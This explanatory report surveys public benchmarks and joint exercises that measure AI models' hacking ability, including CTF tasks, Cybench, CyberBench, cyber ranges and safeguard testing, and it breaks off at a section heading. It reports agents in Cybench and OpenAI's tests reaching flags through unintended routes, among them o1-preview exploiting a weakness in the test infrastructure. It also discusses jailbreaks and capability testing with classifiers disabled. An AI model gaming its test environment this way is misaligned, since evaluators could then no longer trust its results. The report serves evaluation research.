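# Shared tests of AI models' hacking ability: public benchmarks, joint red-teaming and their limits

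## What is a hacking test for an AI model, and why share one?

A hacking test for an AI model is a computer-security exercise that a language model tries to solve in place of a person. The tester sets up a system with a weakness, tells the model what to get hold of, and records whether it succeeds. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Governments also run them, in Britain through the AI Security Institute (AISI), to find out what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that testers run on many models to compare them.

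Many of the tests are modelled on capture the flag (CTF), a kind of contest that security specialists hold for one another. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, behind a security weakness, and a team shows that it got through by producing the string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of forty such challenges, reports that universities, security companies, governments and dedicated clubs all host these contests.

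### One task from start to finish

Suppose a tester builds a small website for an invented bakery. The site exists only for the test and runs on an isolated machine, which is the target. The tester puts the flag, "rye-needs-two-days", in a page of notes behind the staff login. The weakness is simply a staff password left in an old settings file. The model receives a few lines of text giving the site's address, the name of a folder that holds a copy of its code, and the goal, which is to find the flag in the staff notes and submit it.

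A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness (or a scaffold in many papers), to carry out what it writes. The harness passes the instructions to the model, runs the command the model writes in reply, and returns the output so the model can write its next command. A model that works through many steps this way, using tools such as a command line, is called an agent. In the bakery example, the agent lists the files in its folder, opens the settings file, tries the password on the login page and reads the notes. In one of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the agent's copy of the files and kept the real flag on the server. If the bakery's tester does the same, an agent that submits the first flag it finds in its folder scores nothing.

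A program compares the submitted string with the real flag and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. An agent that logged in and then ran out of steps gets the same 0 as one that never opened a file. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task and report the share of successes. The CTF charts in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* average five or ten runs per model.

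The token budget is the most text an agent may process in one attempt, counted in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. A token is about the length of a short word. The budget runs down quickly because the harness usually sends the earlier steps back to the model with each new one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that testers set a limit to keep tests affordable and comparable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Some testers limit the number of commands instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a suite of 50 challenges from the security firm Irregular in which the agent may issue up to 1,000 commands.

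The number of tokens an agent needs depends heavily on the length of the task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a score of zero may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. The budget also affects a model's time horizon, a common summary of its ability. The time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

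### Four kinds of test

The easiest tests to run give the model no target to attack and only ask it questions about security, many of them multiple-choice. CyberMetric, one of the examples in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), has 10,000 questions. Developers can use such tests early on, and to check that a new version of a model has not got worse, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that on their own they may not reflect the competence of a more advanced attacker. For example, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better on knowledge questions, while its average solve rate on forty public CTF challenges stayed at a level that Amazon considered safe. Amazon took this to suggest that more knowledge had not made the model better at carrying out attacks.

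Single challenges, like the bakery, test practical skill. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* defines a capability as the ability to apply knowledge to achieve a goal, and adds that the same capability can look quite different in different settings. For example, gathering information about a company from outside has little in common with doing so from inside its network. A single challenge usually covers one skill in one setting. The Beam report, which relies on Irregular's challenges, notes that they are closed off from the internet and that the flag is planted, so a strong result is necessary but not sufficient evidence of real offensive ability.

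A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can try a multi-step attack. AISI began by adapting public CTF challenges, then built its own ranges because the challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Counting completed steps allows partial credit for unfinished attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

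A newer range, Zero Energy, imitates a research company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The direct way to measure it is to set the same tasks to two groups of people and give only one group the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats uplift and autonomous attack as separate routes to harm, yet uses CTF challenges as its core method for measuring uplift. The Beam report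 likewise calls its suite a meaningful proxy for uplift, although no human takes part in it. Testing the model alone is understandable, since testing people is slow and expensive, but it is a weak way to measure uplift. A model that fails alone may still save a competent attacker days of work, and one that succeeds may add little for someone who could have solved the challenge anyway.

### What a model can do and what its safeguards allow

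A company that releases a model usually protects it with several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds classifiers (programs that recognise and block dangerous exchanges) and monitors accounts. Testing these safeguards is separate from testing the model's capability. OpenAI, for instance, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, so these figures measure how often each model refused despite such attempts, not how well it can attack a network.

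If the tester gives the bakery task to a released model and the model declines, it scores 0, the same as a model that tried and failed. Testers would not learn from that score what the model could do if somebody later found a jailbreak. This is the main reason capability tests often run with safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can have the developers' cyber classifiers disabled, and does so to assess the most that a model can do. The score then applies to a configuration that the public cannot use. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI stressed this about its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI examined that model's safeguards separately.

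Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Much safeguard testing is done this way. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, leaves red-teaming out of its guidance on evaluation practice.

Even without safeguards, a test score can understate a model's hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions models from which outsiders, using a better scaffold, reportedly got more hacking ability than testers had measured before release. A capability score is better read as the most that one team got out of the model, which may be less than the model can do.

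### Why share a test?

If every team builds its own hacking test, nobody can compare the results. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the existing benchmarks and finds them not directly comparable, because the tasks, the scaffold and the definition of success all differ between studies. A shared test fixes at least the tasks and the definition of success.

Sharing a test also saves labour. Before an agent can attempt anything, someone has to build the isolated machines, connect the model to them and write the scripts that start each run. Teams rewrite this code for each new benchmark, according to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. The institute's free software package lets them describe a test in two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the machines it needs. With Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, users can install the whole Stanford benchmark and run it on a model of their choice with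 one command.

Companies may report their models' results selectively, so it helps if outsiders can run the same tests and check their claims. Cruz and Aji (2026) note in *LLM Olympiad* that companies tried up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and disclosed only the best. On a hacking test, a company may want a high score if it sells its model to defenders, or a low score if it has to show that the model is safe to release. A poor harness or a small budget can easily produce a low score.

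Finally, release rules need a test to refer to. Amazon's safety framework requires an evaluation of hacking ability, so that the company does not release a model that makes attacks significantly easier for malicious people. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses knowledge questions, Cybench and expert red teams for this evaluation. Governments have similar needs, and the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing American models in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, a rule that names only the test is imprecise, because a model's score also depends on how many tokens it can use. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it on the other side of a threshold.

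The groups involved want different things from a test. University researchers and the volunteers who contribute to open-source test collections want one that others can rerun and extend. AI companies want to know whether they can release a model, and they want others to believe the answer. Government bodies care most about sound methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asks for comments on draft guidance meant to support validity, transparency and reproducibility. Security firms such as Irregular, which works for AI companies and governments, need tasks that stay hard.

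David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that by the end of 2025 his firm considered public hacking tests "useless" because of saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. Slater sells an alternative, so he has a stake in this verdict, but it is still reasonable to ask, as he does, for tests that use longer attacks in realistic surroundings and record the effort and cost they take.

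### Open tests and secret tests

Publishing the bakery task lets anyone inspect it, find mistakes in it and run it on a new model, but it also makes the answer public. Leakage is any route by which a test's answers reach the model. If the solution gets into the text a company uses to train its next model, the leakage is called contamination, and the model may recall the password file without searching for it. If an agent with internet access finds someone's write-up during the test, the leakage is called solution lookup. In both cases, the program that checks the flag records a success.

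The obvious remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks stay private, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the owner of a private benchmark alone decides who may take it, which tasks it contains and how to score them. FrontierMath, a largely hidden set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives this objection some support. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) recounts that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after OpenAI had announced its own result on it. Outsiders also had little chance of spotting the errors that an internal review later found in some of the questions.

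Keeping a test private does not fully protect its answers. A company that sells access to a model usually runs it on its own servers, so testers have to send the questions there, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. In a hacking test, every file the agent opens and every reply from the target is also sent to the model, so by the end of a successful run the company's servers have received the solution too.

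There are several compromises between secrecy and openness. A tester can publish half of the tasks and keep the other half secret. A model that does much better on the public half has probably seen those tasks before. A neutral body can also hold the secret data, a role NIST has taken on in a programme of voluntary tests on unpublished material. Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam, in which the organisers publish the rules but not the tasks, companies commit to a version of their model, every model is run on the same harness, and everything becomes public afterwards. This keeps the tasks secret until the exam is over, but each exam then needs new ones, and a realistic network costs far more to replace than a page of questions.

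*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the need for trust by technical means. The model's owner and the tester both load their secrets into an enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The test then runs, and only the overall results come out. In the pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety questions. The cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy. Google owned both the model and the cloud in this case, so the tester was in effect relying on the chip makers. The pilot did not include a hacking test, which would be harder to run because the scheme allows hidden code only if that code makes no network calls, and an agent on a cyber range spends hours sending commands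 to other machines.

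## How do the public benchmarks work?

Most of the hacking benchmarks researchers cite are open, so anyone can download the tasks, the target machines and the answers. The older ones reuse challenges written for human contests, while several newer ones use flaws from real software. Researchers often built a new set because the existing ones were too easy, too old or too narrow. Several groups worked at the same time, so the history is not a neat sequence.

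### Beginner tasks and past contests

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a programming test in which a model can run its code, look at the result and try again. It also added a harder set, InterCode-CTF, of 100 hacking tasks from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. Each task gives the agent an instruction and some files, and the agent must find a hidden flag. This may require searching a file system or working out what a deliberately scrambled program does.

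Each challenge has a small file with its description and correct flag, as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) explains. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), which tests small models on this set, an agent that submits a wrong flag can keep working and try again. Retries do little harm because most flags are too long to guess.

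InterCode's tasks are easy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the InterCode team took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could help a professional attacker.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) takes harder tasks from CSAW, a yearly security event at New York University whose first round draws more than 3,000 students and professionals. The researchers started with 568 old challenges and, by publication, had checked 200 by hand, dating from 2017 to 2023. Some of the older challenges run only with outdated versions of other software, so the team stored each target as an image, a frozen copy of the machine with the right versions already installed.

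Because the tasks come from a real contest, the team could compare models with the people who entered. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 finals, above the human median of 1,321, but scored nothing on the 2023 finals. Shao and colleagues attribute such swings to differences in difficulty and to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's training data ended before the 2023 contest, so leaked answers may have helped it on the 2022 finals. The models were weak overall in 2024, and none solved more than one in eight challenges in any category.

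Many benchmarks compare a submitted string with the correct one because this takes few resources, needs no expert and produces the same result every time. Designers still have to decide what counts as an answer. Shao and colleagues fail a model that does not use the flag-checking tool correctly. Cybench's grader also searches the output of the agent's commands, so an agent that has printed the flag scores 1 even if it never submits it.

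### Cybench

At about the same time as the New York team, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford wanted professional-level tasks and a less subjective measure of difficulty. In CSAW, challenge writers decide how many points a challenge is worth before anyone has tried it. AISI and OpenAI already tested models on professional challenges, but outsiders could not run those tests.

The Stanford team rated public contests by how many of their challenges still worked, how easy these were to run and how good the published solutions were. It then chose 40 tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Because these contests were recent, fewer models could have been trained on their solutions. Sixteen of the tasks are cryptography puzzles, eight concern websites and six involve working out what a program does without its source code, while only two are in the category for taking control of running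 software. A Cybench score therefore depends far more on spotting misused encryption than on breaking into a live program.

Contest challenges often stop working once the contest is over, so the Cybench team wrote a script to solve each task wherever the steps could be automated. An automatic check runs the script and compares its output with the real flag. This shows that a solution exists, but an agent may still reach the flag by an unintended route. In an early version of Cybench, the agent and the target shared one environment, and one agent opened the target from the inside. Another agent found a flag in data left over from the setup. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview got round a broken challenge through a weakness in the test infrastructure. A program that only compares strings would have recorded a success in all these cases, because the string was correct. Zhang and colleagues found the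 faults in Cybench by reading the agents' runs.

#### First-solve time

Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. Teams have good reason to hurry, since contests reward the first solve with extra points or prizes. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the tasks were chosen to spread fairly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. However, the contests did not all record the times in the same way.

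| Contest | Organiser | Tasks in Cybench | Teams in the contest | How the Stanford team got the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox (2024) | Company | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every challenge, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | Contest club | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements of first solves, counted from each challenge's release |
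| Glacier (2023) | Contest club | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements of first solves, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | Government | 2 | More than 500 | Estimates from the organisers' manual announcements |

The HackTheBox times are probably too long, because a team outside the top eight may have solved a challenge earlier, and the clock also includes any time the eight teams spent on other challenges first. One of the HKCert times is partly a guess. The organisers announced the first solves of a challenge called MOTP 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, but they had released a second batch of challenges after 4 hours. Because the organisers had labelled MOTP as easy, the Stanford team assumed it belonged to the second batch and recorded 52 minutes. If that assumption is wrong, the true time is more than five times as long.

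First-solve time also measures only the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, whereas a time horizon is based on how long one skilled person would take. A task with a first-solve time of one hour could easily take an ordinary professional a day.

Despite these problems, the measure predicted quite well what models could do in 2024. The team gave eight models one attempt at each task, with at most 15 steps. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 tasks with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less, and none of the other 29. The measure was less reliable among the easy tasks, where all eight models failed one that had taken people only 4 minutes.

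#### Subtasks

Across all models and tasks, fewer than one attempt in ten produced the flag, so the plain scores hardly separated the models. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each task into a series of questions, or subtasks, that lead up to the flag.

MOTP, for instance, is a login page that requires a password and several one-time codes. In the guided version, the agent first has to say which file contains the login details, then which file contains the flaw in the check on the one-time codes. It then answers two questions about the nature of the flaw, and for the fifth and last question it has to give the flag. GPT-4o got only the second question wrong and found the flag, which it had failed to do without the questions.

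This gives each model three scores. The unguided score is the share of flags it finds without help. The subtask-guided score is the share it finds after working through the questions. The subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly, which in the MOTP example is four fifths. The leaderboard on Cybench's website has a column for each score and another for the longest first-solve time among the tasks a model solved.

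Subtasks gave the team much more information about the models. In almost 59% of model-task pairs, the model answered at least one question correctly. Subtask scores also ranked the models differently. OpenAI's o1-preview found only 10% of the flags unguided but had the highest subtask score, 46.8%, so it often understood part of a problem it could not finish.

The subtask score also has weaknesses. The questions reveal part of the solution, because an agent asked to name the flawed file knows that there is one. The score also depends on how often a model submits an answer within the five steps allowed per question. GPT-4o scored 28.7%, far below o1-preview, mainly because it answered only half of the questions, while o1-preview answered more than three quarters. Of the answers they submitted, about 58% of GPT-4o's were correct, compared with 60% of o1-preview's.

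#### How Cybench became the usual reference

The American and British AI safety institutes used Cybench in late 2024, when they jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies widely use Cybench and NYU CTF Bench to evaluate their models. Amazon relies on Cybench for its release decisions.

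Several features probably helped Cybench become widely used. It was the first open set with professional-level tasks, and its forty tasks are few enough to run on every new model. First-solve times also let officials who know nothing about cryptography understand a result, such as a model solving a task that took the best human team an hour. The strongest models now get full marks, so Cybench is mostly useful for showing that a weaker model has caught up. Companies can still cite it to compare a new model with its predecessors.

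Zhang and colleagues considered whether publishing the tasks and the agent would help criminals. They decided to publish, partly because similar code was already public and partly because the agents of 2024 could not complete difficult tasks. The second reason is weaker now. They also argued that defenders can use the same tools to look for weaknesses and that governments need evidence others can check, and neither argument depends on how good the models are.

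### Original challenges and wider questions

Solutions to public contests eventually end up in training data, however recent the contest. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) therefore introduced 15 challenges written from scratch, with 11 made public and 4 kept private. In one, the agent searches a very long record of typed commands for a password. In another, it downloads a large file over a slow connection and computes a number that identifies the file's contents.

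3CB is also designed to show which parts of an attack a model can carry out. Contest categories such as cryptography do not show this, because they describe skills. The 3CB challenges follow ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the American research organisation MITRE. It contains 202 techniques and 14 tactics, which include getting into a network, moving between machines and taking data out. The paper claims to cover every tactic, although its list of challenges names only 13 of the 14.

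Choosing tasks this way shows what the benchmark leaves out. With about one challenge per tactic, more than nine tenths of the techniques remain untested. A model that passes the challenge for moving between machines has shown that it can do so by one method. The held-out part has only four tasks, so one extra solve raises the score by 25 percentage points. It can reveal a model that has memorised all the public answers, but not one that has memorised far fewer.

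Meta's CyberSecEval series covers risks that hidden-flag challenges cannot measure. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the first two versions as tests of whether a model writes insecure code, agrees to help with attacks or can exploit flaws. They also tested how easily a model can be manipulated by prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material it reads. The third version added tests of social engineering (tricking people), helping human attackers and carrying out attacks without human involvement. Meta ran these tests while developing its Llama 3 models and published every part that does not need manual work.

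CyberSecEval is harder to summarise than Cybench because it mixes different kinds of tests. Whether a model agrees to help with an attack depends largely on its safeguards, while whether it can exploit a flaw depends on its capability, so readers have to interpret these results separately. The manual tests are also difficult to share, since another laboratory would have to find its own participants and would be comparing different people as well as different models.

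### Benchmarks built on real flaws

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that contest challenges differ from real software in important ways. A challenge typically has a few files with tens or hundreds of lines of code, while a real system may have hundreds of thousands of files. Contest authors also plant a flaw for somebody to find, whereas real flaws usually arise by accident and any given file may not contain one.

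Some benchmarks use software flaws that somebody has already found and reported. CVE-Bench is named after the CVE list, a public catalogue of such flaws, and uses web applications that contain serious ones. Its grader checks for the effects of a successful attack, such as a change to the database or a login as administrator. CyberGym uses flaws in open-source programs, and the agent must produce a file that makes the program crash.

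A grader can check this without a flag. Suppose the bakery's website uses a library for reading pictures, which crashed when a picture file gave a false width until its maintainers fixed it. The tester builds two copies of the library, one from just before the fix and one from just after, and gives the agent the old version's source code. The agent has to produce a picture file that crashes the old version.

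The grader then opens the file with both copies. If the old copy crashes and the repaired one does not, the crash depends on something the repair changed, and the agent scores 1. If neither copy crashes, the agent scores 0. It also scores 0 if both crash, because the file has then triggered some other problem. A program can misuse its memory without crashing, so testers build the copies with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as they detect such an error.

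Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses this method for 60 of its tasks. Vals AI, which publishes rankings of AI models, took these tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a project that finds bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of inputs until something breaks. All the flaws date from after the period that CyberGym covers. The agent works offline with the source code and the program but no description of the flaw, so it has to find the flaw as well as trigger it.

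#### How this differs from matching a flag

A flag is a fixed string, and an agent scores the point however it obtains that string. In CyberBench, the agent has to submit a file that works. Many different files may pass, because the grader tests what the file does instead of comparing it with a stored answer. An agent therefore cannot succeed by finding a short string in a leftover folder. It could still copy a published crash file, which is one reason to use recent flaws and cut off internet access.

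The method can also produce wrong scores. If the maintainers repaired two flaws at once, an agent that triggers the wrong one still scores 1. If an agent finds a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, both copies crash and the agent scores 0, even though this might be the most valuable result of the test. The comparison also needs a repaired copy that works properly, and Vals AI uses the comparison only where it is valid.

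A crash is also a smaller achievement than a captured flag. In most contest challenges, the attacker obtains something that should have stayed secret. A file that crashes a picture library shows that the library has a flaw, but using that flaw to control the bakery's server would require more work and is sometimes impossible. CyberBench has more realistic code than Cybench but tests less of the attack.

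#### Checking repairs

CyberBench has 56 further tasks in which the agent repairs a flaw. The agent gets the source code, a file that triggers the crash and the sanitizer's report. After the agent edits the code, the grader checks that the program still compiles and that the file no longer triggers the crash. It also runs the program on hidden inputs and compares the results with those of the maintainers' repaired version, so that an agent can't pass by, for example, making an image library reject every image.

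These checks don't show whether a repair is a good one. In one task, three models passed with small changes to a single file, while the maintainers had made a broader correction in two other files. Vals AI notes that a local repair can pass if it blocks the path to the crash, even when the maintainers fixed a more general problem. The underlying mistake might then cause trouble elsewhere in the program.

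Vals AI counts refusals as failures in its CyberBench ranking, so the ranking can show customers which models will help with security work but is a poor guide to capability. In the table of 5 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.07% and ranks 45th out of 48, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.31%. Astra's safeguards are the most likely explanation for its low rank, since it was the stronger of the two on AISI's Zero Energy range.

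Vals AI acknowledges that the tasks are narrow. Most involve memory errors and similar faults in programs that run directly on the processor. They leave out web applications, login systems, the analysis of malicious software and attacks on networks. CVE-Bench covers some of these areas.

### Many sets in one

If each set of tests covers only part of the field, one solution is to run several together. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes CAIBench as a modular benchmark made up of other benchmarks, meant to show how consistently an agent performs across different kinds of security task.

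Running all the tests in one framework makes it easier to see where a model is strong and where it is weak. This is useful because a model's knowledge may not match its practical skill, as Amazon's results for Nova Premier showed. A modular design also lets testers replace a part that has become too easy and keep the rest.

Reducing the results to one number can mislead. Suppose a collection contains 900 knowledge questions and 100 practical challenges. An agent that answers 90% of the questions correctly but solves none of the challenges scores 81% overall, despite showing no practical hacking ability. Weighting the two parts equally would lower the score to 45%, but no one can say that this weighting is right. The parts also measure success differently, since one may count correct answers and another the steps completed in an unfinished attack.

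A combined benchmark also inherits the faults of its parts. If one of the older sets contains broken tasks, or if a model has already seen the answers, the total score is wrong too, and the cause is harder to find among thousands of results. CAIBench is therefore more useful for comparing separate scores on each kind of task than for producing an overall ranking.

### The cost of upkeep

Old benchmarks stay in use for years. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, from September 2026, still uses InterCode-CTF, three years after its publication and long after its tasks stopped challenging the largest models. Beginner tasks are still a sensible choice for small models that run on a local computer. Lee and colleagues also chose NYU CTF Bench for their 2026 experiments.

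Lee and colleagues first had to repair the benchmark. They count 210 tasks, ten more than Shao and colleagues reported in 2024, and set aside four that they had used to develop their own software. Of the remaining 206, 26 (about one in eight) needed modification. Nine lacked files for building the target machine, seven had inconsistencies in their local setup, five had incomplete challenge files, and the team lists the other five as misclassified. The team reconstructed the tasks it could, excluded the rest and promised to release the revised benchmark. Shao and colleagues had checked their challenges by hand two years earlier, so either they missed these faults or the faults appeared later.

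InterCode-CTF has similar problems. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* excludes 10 tasks as erroneous. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out some that cannot be solved, as Google DeepMind had done before, and uses its own corrected copy of the harness. InterCode-CTF scores from two papers can therefore be based on different sets of tasks. If 10 of the 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect agent gets 90% on the full set and 100% on the corrected one.

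A team that finds a fault can correct its own copy, but other teams benefit only if somebody maintains a common version. University researchers have little incentive to maintain one for years after publishing a paper. Cybench's solution scripts make the work easier, because a maintainer can rerun them to see which tasks have stopped working, but a person still has to repair those tasks.

Repairs also make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Vals AI replaced the first version of CyberBench after moving the tasks offline and tightening the grader, and it warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Since it runs the models itself, it could repeat the tests and publish a new table. For an open benchmark, the old scores are scattered across papers by many teams, and some are for models that companies have since withdrawn. When Lee and colleagues wanted to repeat part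 of their experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original model was no longer available.

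## What must be held equal before two scores can be compared?

Even when a benchmark works properly, two teams can run it and measure different things. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes gave each model ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a copy with 39 tasks, gave each model three attempts and stopped any attempt whose cost reached $2.10. Both papers report a success rate on Cybench, but neither figure shows how a model would have done under the other team's rules.

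How much has to be the same depends on the question. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), treats the marking of answers separately from the conditions in which a model produces them. Marking should always be the same, because otherwise a gap between two scores may come from the grader. Conditions can differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. A company choosing between two models for the same job would want equal conditions, while an institute worried about misuse would want each model's best performance. NAAIMES wrote this guidance for tests simpler than those used on hacking agents, but notes that many of the practices apply to agents too.

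### What Inspect fixes and what it leaves open

Inspect Cyber, AISI's package for hacking tests, is built on Inspect, the institute's open-source software for general evaluations. Together they standardise how target machines are set up, how an agent connects to a model, and how each run starts and is scored. Different companies' models use different formats for tool calls, so for the joint exercise AISI suggested code that translates the calls into common Inspect messages, which would let one agent work with both models.

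According to AISI, Inspect Cyber makes it easy to create variants of a task, such as the same target with a different prompt or different tools, and encourages testers to check that a task can be solved, as the Cybench team did with its solution scripts.

Testers who use Inspect still have to choose the agent, the prompt, the token budget, the number of attempts and the model's settings. Kassianik and colleagues used Inspect, as the institutes did, but the two set-ups differed in all the ways described above. Using Inspect therefore doesn't make two teams' scores comparable, but it makes the differences between their set-ups easier to find, because Inspect records runs in a standard form.

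### The third joint exercise

NAAIMES's members had held two joint exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025, and learned that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. In the third, they looked for such effects in tests of agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised the results in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026.

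AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined the EU office and Australia in analysing the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. The institutes ran two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on 79 of InterCode-CTF's tasks. Starting from a common baseline, they changed one setting at a time.

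| Setting | Baseline | Alternatives | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 2.5 million per attempt | 5 million, and smaller budgets simulated from the finished runs | Almost no gain from doubling |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Fewer, calculated from the same runs | Uncertainty levelled off after five |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F hardly changed |
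| Tools | Command line and Python | Each removed in turn | Slight fall |
| Prompt | Standard | Two prompts that ask for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |

In the prompt comparison, which the institutes ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7, Model E succeeded in an average of 67.5% of attempts on InterCode-CTF and Model F in 56.5%. On Cybench, they succeeded in 10.5% and 8.2%. The institutes also fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each setting while accounting for differences in task difficulty. They found that the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for Model E.

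#### Why more tokens did not help

To see how success depends on the token budget, Seah and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run used. They then calculated success rates under smaller budgets, counting a success as a failure if it had used more tokens than the budget allowed. Both models' success rates stopped rising before 1 million tokens. On InterCode-CTF, Model F's success rate was already above 50% with 125,000.

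Doubling Model E's token budget hardly helped on Cybench, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Judging by the transcripts, the extra tokens probably went mostly to repetition, since in 55% of its runs the model at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F often gave up long before its budget was gone, using a tool the harness included for that purpose. The institutes have no Cybench results for Model F with 5 million tokens, so on the harder benchmark the finding is based only on Model E.

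#### Temperature, tools and prompts

A higher temperature makes a model's choice of the next token more random. From the lowest temperature setting to the highest, the number of different tool calls that Model E made on InterCode-CTF rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by 39%.

Model F was probably steadier because two other settings limited it to the 64 most likely tokens, and among those to the ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither restriction. Two models at a temperature of 1.15 are therefore not necessarily being tested under equal conditions. The report's key findings, repeated in AISI's summary, list Model F as the model whose accuracy fell. This contradicts the detailed analysis and looks like a mix-up of the labels.

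When the institutes took away the agents' Python tool, they left Python installed on the machine, and the agents soon found they could run it from the command line. Scores fell only a little, but token use on InterCode-CTF rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Comparing scores alone would have missed most of the effect. Seah and colleagues suggest removing Python altogether next time.

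The exercise found no significant effect from changing the prompt, but that doesn't mean there was none. With a prompt that included a worked example, Model F's average on InterCode-CTF fell from 56.5% to 50.8%, and Model E's fell from 67.5% to 62.8%. A company could easily present a gap of that size as progress between two versions of a model. The exercise was too small to tell whether the prompt caused the drops. Seah and colleagues warn that their uncertainty ranges are wide, that they tried only two alternatives each for prompts and tools, and that two models may not represent others.

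#### Broken environments

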